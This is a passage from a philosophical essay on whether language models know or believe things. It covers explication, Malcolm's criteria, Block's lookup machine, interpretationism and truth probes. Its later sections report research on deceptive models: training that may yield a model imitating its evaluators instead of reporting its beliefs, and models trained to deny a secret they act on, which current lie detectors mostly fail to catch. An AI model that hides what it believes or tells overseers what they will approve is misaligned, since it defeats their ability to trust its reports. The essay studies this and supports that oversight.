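Here *ξ* is the amount of the property, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on it, *α* is the starting level and *ε* is random error. For example, if naming a source is harder for models than for equally knowledgeable people, *α* is lower for models on questions that require a source, and the total score will underestimate what the models know.

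This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Sühr and colleagues draw. Evaluators shouldn't interpret scores on human tests as human traits until they have checked that the questions work the same way for models, but the questions may still be useful. The check isn't simple, because comparing equally knowledgeable people and models requires some questions that already work the same way for both. Plain questions about facts are better candidates for this than questions about being talkative.

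### Replacing "knows" with defined terms

Scientists often avoid such problems by changing the word. Austin noticed that they seldom ask whether something is "real". A chemist asks instead whether a substance is denatured or is an allotropic form, as diamond and graphite are forms of carbon. Austin approved of the new terms, calling them "cash-value substitutes".

Carnap later called this kind of replacement "explication". It exchanges an inexact word for one with explicit rules, as physicists did when they supplemented "warm" with "temperature". He held that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for stating general laws and, if possible, simple. Similarity can give way to the other aims. People once counted whales as fish, but zoologists' narrower concept of fish proved more useful because the animals it covers have much more in common.

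An evaluator could explicate "knows" by dividing it into several terms:

| What someone might ask | Defined term | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model ever learn this? | Retained | Whether it can complete the passage that states the fact |
| Can it tell me? | Recalled | Right answers to ten rewordings, each in a new conversation |
| Can it rule out the likely mistakes? | Distinguished | Which named wrong answers it rejects |
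| Can it use the fact? | Applied | Success in tasks that depend on the fact |
| Will it remember what I said? | Held in conversation | Right answers later in the same conversation |

These terms allow for a model that has one ability without another, and they specify which conversations count. They don't cover every possible case, since a future model might share memories between conversations in a way that the last row leaves out.

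Chalmers makes a smaller change by adding a prefix: he says that models have "quasi-beliefs", which lets people discuss how a model behaves without first settling whether it really believes anything. Queloz and Beckmann keep the word "understanding" but redefine it for models. They require a model to have sound internal mechanisms that it reliably uses in the right cases and that control its answer.

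They also argue against giving up such words entirely. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis could speak only of pattern-matching, but she would still have to separate patterns that reflect the causes of a disease from superficial ones, which is much the same distinction under another name. Their definition suits her purpose well, but it is hard to apply if, as Freiesleben says, researchers have mostly explained narrow behaviours.

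Replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one, which Carnap called explication, always risks changing the subject. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this was like offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. The textbook may be accurate, but it doesn't explain what the person wanted to understand. Even "temperature" doesn't fully replace "warm", since air at the same temperature feels colder in a strong wind.

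The risk is greater when the new concept keeps the old name. If a headline says that a model "knows" 94 per cent of medical facts, readers will assume that it can also use them, as they would expect a doctor to. "Recalled 94 per cent" is less likely to mislead them. A mother who asks whether an AI homework tutor knows any history may only want to find out whether her son can rely on it. Scores for recall and application would help her with that, but not if she wants to find out whether there is anything there that knows.

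## Does meeting the criteria show anything beyond behaviour?

A mother who asks whether anything in her son's AI tutor knows history could be asking several things. She may want to know whether something inside the tutor represents the fact that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, as a line on a map represents a coast. She may want to know how the tutor produces its answers, since a boy who reads the date off his sleeve gives the same answer as one who remembers it. Or she may want to know whether the tutor is conscious.

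These questions can have different answers. A system could contain a representation of the date that plays no part in what it says. It could also produce its answers much as a person does but experience nothing. Consciousness is the least connected to ordinary talk of knowing, because the pupil still knows the date during dreamless sleep. Her knowledge is therefore not an experience, though someone could hold that only beings that sometimes have experiences can know anything.

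Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Whether the sceptic would be mistaken depends on how behaviour relates to the belief it is evidence for.

### Criteria and symptoms

In the 1930s Wittgenstein distinguished two kinds of evidence, criteria and symptoms. His example in *The Blue Book* was angina, then a name for a throat infection. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, then finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is a defining criterion of the disease, because it counts as evidence by virtue of what the word means. A red throat is a symptom, which counts as evidence because experience has shown that people with angina usually have one.

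If right answers were only a symptom of knowing a date, somebody would have had to observe the answers and the knowledge together, using some other way to tell who knew the date. Nobody seems to have a way that doesn't rely on what people say and do. If right answers are a defining criterion of knowing the date, a sceptic who accepts that the answers are right and still denies the knowledge has misunderstood the word "know".

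Malcolm thought that what people say and do is a defining criterion of what they feel. In "Knowledge of Other Minds" he used this idea against John Stuart Mill, who had argued by analogy that since his own groans go with pain, other people's groans probably do too. Malcolm objected that to understand Mill's conclusion, a person must already know what would show that someone else was in pain. Anyone who knows this, he argued, already has a criterion and doesn't need the analogy.

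Groaning is a criterion of pain only in suitable circumstances. If the person also winks, for example, the groan may not count. Dbaeden's *Dreaming*, a thesis on Malcolm's book of the same name, reports that Malcolm thought nobody could list all these circumstances, because the list is indefinite. Malcolm also denied that fixing the criterion for something defines it. What a man says and does is the criterion of his having a sore foot, but his words and actions aren't the sore foot. Similarly, a model's answers might establish that it knows the date without themselves being that knowledge.

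Malcolm's *Dreaming* (1959) took this approach further. He held that a person's sincere report of a dream on waking settles whether they dreamed. He accepted that people dream, but thought it made no sense to ask whether the report matched an experience during sleep, because nothing could decide the question. Sleep researchers had begun to time dreams by the sleeper's rapid eye movements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, Malcolm replied that they were changing the concept of dreaming, not discovering more about it. If they adopted eye movements as the criterion, people would have to be told on waking whether they had dreamed.

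Suppose an engineer claims, based on a model's internal activity, that the model believes the Suez Canal opened in 1859, although it says 1869 and relies on that date in every test. By Malcolm's reasoning, the engineer is using a new concept of belief and shouldn't present the result as a discovery about belief in the ordinary sense.

Malcolm's account of dreams has strange consequences. He had to call it "not quite serious" to say that a dog whining and twitching in its sleep is dreaming. Dbaeden adds the case of a man who is convinced that a car in his dream had striking paintwork but can't remember what was striking about it. Malcolm would have to say that there may be no answer to what was striking. Dbaeden argues that people use several kinds of evidence for dreams, including cries and movements, and that Malcolm gave one kind too much weight and the rest too little. An evaluator who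 treats answers as the only criterion of belief does the same, since people also judge what someone believes by what they do.

Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, raises a more general doubt about arguments that tie sensation to behaviour in this way. They tend to assume that the meaning of a mental word depends on how people find out whether it applies. Few philosophers now accept that assumption, because people can understand claims they have no way to check. Anyone can understand the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, for example, though nobody could check it.

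Even if Malcolm was right about people, a sceptic could say that the usual criterion doesn't apply to a language model, just as it doesn't apply to a speaker who winks. Malcolm's account has no rule for deciding whether the sceptic is right. It also leaves open what, if anything, inside a model represents the date.

### Bread in the larder

Austin defended everyday knowledge of other minds differently. He pointed out that people speak of "signs" or "symptoms" of a thing only in contrast to inspecting the thing itself. Dark clouds are signs of a storm, but people don't speak of signs of a storm when it is directly overhead. The philosopher John Wisdom had described looking in the larder and finding "all the signs" of bread. Austin replied that someone who sees, touches and tastes the loaf has found bread, whereas crumbs would be a sign of it. If everything we could ever find were only a sign,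 the bread itself would always be out of reach, and Wisdom had given no reason to think it is.

Austin said the same about anger. A twitching eyebrow is a sign that a man is getting angry or holding his anger in, but a punch is an act that vents it. Austin thought that being angry, like having mumps, is a whole pattern of events, so it is silly to ask which part is really the anger. The pattern includes a feeling, so he wasn't reducing anger to behaviour. He thought an observer seems to need some experience of being angry to know that a man is angry, but needn't feel that man's anger.

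Austin didn't claim that this carries over to belief. He thought that knowing a man thinks two and two make four was probably different in important respects from knowing he is angry, and he set such cases aside. One difference makes it easier for a model to count as a believer, because believing that the canal opened in 1869 doesn't feel like anything in particular, so a model without feelings wouldn't obviously be missing part of the pattern. But belief is harder to recognise in another way, because anger has natural displays, while almost any action can express a belief, depending on what the believer wants. An observer therefore needs to see much more, and one right answer about the canal is only a small part of it.

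Austin also allowed that something could look and taste like bread but be a synthetic substitute. A sceptic who says that models have a substitute for belief must explain how it differs from belief, or the claim remains a suspicion.

If he says the difference is consciousness, Austin is little help to either side. Austin listed ways in which a man who seems angry might not be: he might be feeling some other emotion on this occasion, he might always feel something different when others would feel angry, or he might feel nothing at all. In everyday life such doubts arise in special cases and people have ways of looking into them, but the doubt whether a model feels anything arises in every case, and there is no established way to resolve it.

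### Inferring what nobody can see

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor rejected the choice between criteria and symptoms. Their paper *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965) attributes to Wittgenstein a doctrine it calls "logical behaviorism" and sketches an alternative. Particle physics illustrates the kind of reasoning they had in mind. A charged particle leaves a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber, but the trail isn't part of what "particle" means, and physicists didn't learn of the connection by seeing particles and trails side by side. They accept that the particles exist because a theory that includes them explains the trails and much else.

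On this view, people infer each other's beliefs and dreams in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Chihara and Fodor, who judge such inferences by the "simplicity, plausibility, and predictive adequacy of an explanatory system as a whole". Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number meets this standard fairly well, since it is simple and predicts decisions that the researchers did not use to fit it.

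If Chihara and Fodor are right, a model's passing a good test is evidence of an internal cause of its answers. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the answers. But even claims about what people believe are then hypotheses that later discoveries could refute. If neuroscientists found nothing in the pupil's brain that corresponded to the date, Chihara and Fodor's view would give us a reason to doubt that she had ever known it. Most people would sooner doubt the neuroscientists, which suggests Austin was right that behaviour can be more than a clue.

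Hilary Putnam criticised Malcolm along similar lines in the early 1960s. He compared words about the mind to the names of diseases such as polio. Doctors recognised polio by its effects long before anyone found the virus. After the discovery, they could say that some patients with those effects had never had polio, and that others had been infected without becoming paralysed. They had learned more about the same disease, and Putnam thought researchers studying eye movements could likewise be learning more about dreams.

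Putnam also imagined a community of "super-spartans", who disapprove so strongly of showing pain that they have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they still calmly mention that something hurts. He then imagined people who suppress even the remark. They are in pain, he argued, but show no pain behaviour, so pain can't consist in behaviour. Someone who thinks pain is tied to behaviour can reply that these people still have a tendency to scream, which they are holding back. Pain is an experience, and it is harder to invent a similar story about belief. A man can keep a belief secret all his life, but it is unclear what it would mean for him to believe there is a step in front of him if he has no tendency to lift his foot, mention the step or infer anything from it.

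### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test by typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. After each message from the user, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would give the canal's date however the question was worded, stick to it when challenged and catch the mistake in the novelist's chapter. Block held that the machine had no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies came from its programmers.

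The example is about how answers are produced, and it doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. The table must contain "1869" an enormous number of times, but no single state of the machine accounts for all its right answers. If an engineer changes the table's entry for one wording of the question, the other answers stay the same, whereas if a teacher convinces the pupil that the date is wrong, many of her answers change together.

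Millière and Buckner explain that language models are not literally machines of this kind. They memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and there is a limit to how much they can memorise. A rough calculation shows that they are far too small to store Block's table. If a user has 100 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 100<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>40</sup>, possible conversations of 20 turns. Even if a model had a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) numerical settings and each could hold a whole conversation, it would have room for only one in 10<sup>28</sup> of them.

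A model must therefore work out most of its replies, but it may not do so as a person would. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered its representation of one square, it chose a next move that would have been legal on the altered board. The model thus had an internal representation of the board that affected its moves. But later studies suggest that it works out the position with a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. This differs both from looking up answers in Block's table and from a careful player's reasoning.

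### The case that nothing further is needed

Interpretationists think the sceptic asks for something that nobody demands of people. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends looking inside models, but acknowledges that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires very successfully when they had almost no access to what went on in anyone's head. Decision theorists can work out how strongly someone believes something from that person's preferences alone, if the preferences are consistent enough.

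Suppose surgeons open the pupil's skull and find an unfamiliar jelly where her brain should be. Her friends would conclude that a creature can have beliefs without a brain, not that she had never believed anything. They attributed the belief about the canal to her because, together with what she wanted, it explained what she wrote in the exam, how she bet in a quiz and why she objected to the heroine's voyage. Somebody who could calculate the movement of every particle in the jelly, but had no concept of belief, might predict each of these events without seeing what they had in common. An interpretationist thinks that having a belief consists in fitting such a pattern, and that the surgeons therefore have no further fact to find.

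Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in 2025. Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, based on the fact that models can invent names for things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn with typed characters. A model can inherit the meaning of "Suez" from the people who wrote its training text, but not the meaning of a name nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model intends the new name to refer to that part of the picture, if attributing beliefs and intentions to the model is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour.

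Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional view relies on even less theory. To believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Nobody has all of them, and there may be no yes-or-no answer about someone who has half. This view can accommodate the model that used the false inverse cube law to solve problems but marked it as a mistake in someone else's text. A dispositionalist can describe what the model tends to do in each setting and deny that there is a hidden fact about what it *really* believed. Schwitzgebel's list includes some dispositions to have feelings, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false. A model without experiences would lack these, but it might have enough of the others to count as believing.

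Block's machine is a problem for both views because it has every disposition that could show up in a typed conversation. Their defenders could accept that it has beliefs, or say that a concept made for real creatures needn't fit a machine too big to build. A better reply is to add the modest condition that the same state, or a few connected ones, must account for many of the answers. People seem to assume this when they explain several of someone's actions by one belief. Researchers can test it in a model by altering the state and checking whether the answers change together. The condition restricts how the answers are produced, but it doesn't require consciousness or a state that resembles anything in a human brain.

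Knowledge requires more than belief, whichever of these views is right. If a model learned the canal's date from a page of invented dates, and that date happened to be correct, the model could pass every behavioural test for believing that the canal opened in 1869 but still not know it, because it would be right by luck. Evaluators can't detect this from the answers alone, so they need to look at what the model learned from.

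### Looking for truth inside a model

Some philosophers hold that a believer must have an internal state that represents what it believes, as well as the right pattern of behaviour. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions that most theories of representation share. The state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. Many theories also require that the state can be wrong. If a frog's brain responds to bees as well as flies, a theory must explain why the response means "fly" and is sometimes mistaken, rather than "fly or bee" and always right. The usual explanation is that evolution selected the response because it helped frogs catch flies. Training might play the same role in a model, especially when developers reward factually accurate answers.

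Probes test for information. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues described a probe that needed no examples labelled true or false, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took a question, such as whether the canal opened in 1869, and made two statements from it by answering once "Yes" and once "No". The probe reads the model's internal activity for each and gives it a probability of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> for "Yes" and *p*<sup>−</sup> for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this penalty as small as possible:

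penalty = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]<sup>2</sup> + [min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)]<sup>2</sup>

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

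Other properties besides truth behave like this. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could do equally well by detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the wording of "Yes" and "No", and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, though it may be something else.

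Other early probes, trained on labelled examples, had a similar problem. One set was more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but the test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes were detecting something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

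Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about facts the model should know | Other properties, such as being easy to confirm online, may coincide with truth in the test sentences |
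| Coherence | Rewordings get the same reading, negations get the opposite one, and the method also works on combined statements | "Most Westerners believe it" may be nearly as coherent as truth |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works for cities, numbers, people and so on | A model may keep track of truth in different ways for different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in producing its output | Researchers don't know what else shapes the output, so they can't always say what effect to expect |

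They illustrate the use criterion with an imagined experiment in which a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. Researchers then shift the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation.

The standards are demanding, and there was already some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no representation in a model meets the standards, attributing beliefs to the model would be much less helpful. An interpretationist could disagree, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts belief doesn't require an internal representation. They looked inside models partly because there was so little behaviour to go on.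 In 2024 they could say that models did no long-term planning and had few ways of affecting the world. That is no longer true of models that spend hours working with tools, so a better reason for looking inside now is that a model may say one thing and believe another.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Gekhman and colleagues found evidence that models can hold information that never appears in their answers. They asked three small models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They ranked the possible answers to each question in two ways, using the probabilities that the model assigned to words and using a probe on its internal activity. They call knowledge "hidden" if the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any method based on the probabilities does. The probe's advantage averaged 40 per cent across the models, ranging from 14 per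 cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers made sure the probe didn't learn the test facts during its own training, so the information must have come from the model. It is less clear that the model *knew* these facts. The model didn't use the information to answer those questions, so the representation meets the standard of accuracy but not of use. If a pupil's diary contains the right date but she never writes it in an exam, however many attempts she gets, few people would say she clearly knows it.

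Asking a different question also revealed some of the hidden knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues showed a model a possible answer and asked whether it was correct, the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its own attempts at answering suggested. In Llama's case, this accounts for the probe's small advantage. So an evaluator who suspects that a model knows more than its answers show should ask in another way before concluding that only a probe could reveal the knowledge.

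### Honest answers and approved answers

Developers would like to train a model to report what it believes, even on subjects they can't check. They can't see the model's beliefs, so one natural method is to reward the answers they judge to be true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that this method isn't guaranteed to work.

Suppose a model reviews computer programs, and engineers can reliably check short programs but overlook subtle faults in long ones. They train the model on short programs and judge every one correctly. Training could produce an honest model, whose answers match what it believes about whether a program works, or a model whose answers match what the engineers would conclude. Both would give the same answers throughout training and get perfect scores. Their answers would differ only on long programs with faults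 that the engineers would miss.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the feedback reflects the evaluator's best guess, that this guess is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform equally well in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce the system that imitates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods might favour one kind of system over the other. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide up the world in the same way and that every question has a clear meaning. They leave open whether feedback based on a model's internal activity could do better.

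The result concerns training, but the reasoning also applies to tests. No set of short programs could show an evaluator which of the two models she had. An interpretationist can accept this without admitting that belief is anything beyond behaviour, because the two models would behave differently if given a long program. Since a model has many dispositions that nobody has observed, looking inside it may be useful even to someone who thinks belief is only a pattern of dispositions. It may help to predict behaviour in cases that nobody can test.

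### Checking a probe

To test whether a probe detects beliefs, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes, and so far they have used its behaviour to identify them. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, assuming it knew those answers. Lie detectors depend on a similar assumption. One set of probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply is labelled a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

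The probe that needed no labels still depends on behaviour or known facts. Its penalty is the same whether it gives 0.9 to the true statement and 0.1 to the false one or the reverse, so it can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is true. If a probe could be tracking either truth or popular opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ and some evidence of which one the model follows. The standard of use also refers to behaviour, because meeting it depends on how the output changes when researchers alter a representation.

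In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe the resulting circularity. Anyone testing a lie detector must show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. The researchers trained models to hold a secret and deny it. One model's secret was that the user was a woman. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. But it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, and it chose the feminine forms when it translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French. The translation is persuasive for the ordinary reason that the model acted on what it denied knowing.

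Two established detectors had worked well on models told to lie, but they scored 0.52 and 0.50 on these trained models, where guessing scores 0.5. A new probe scored 0.65. A program that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose secrets were visible in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

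A probe could still correct the impression that behaviour gives. Sleep researchers connected rapid eye movements with dreams by waking people up and asking them. Once that connection was well established, they could infer that a sleeper who had shown the movements but remembered nothing had probably been dreaming. A probe could be trusted in the same way if it agreed with what models say and do in many varied cases where their words and actions fit together. Evaluators could then give it some weight in a similar case where a model's words and actions conflict. The results for trained lies show how quickly the grounds for trusting a probe can disappear when the new case is of a different kind.

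Researchers can't yet train a probe for consciousness, because they would need clear cases to train it on and there is no language model that evaluators agree is conscious. Success at long and complicated tasks doesn't show that a model is conscious, since Millière and Buckner note that a system could count as an agent without being conscious. A model's own report doesn't show it either, because developers can train a model to say that it is conscious or that it isn't.
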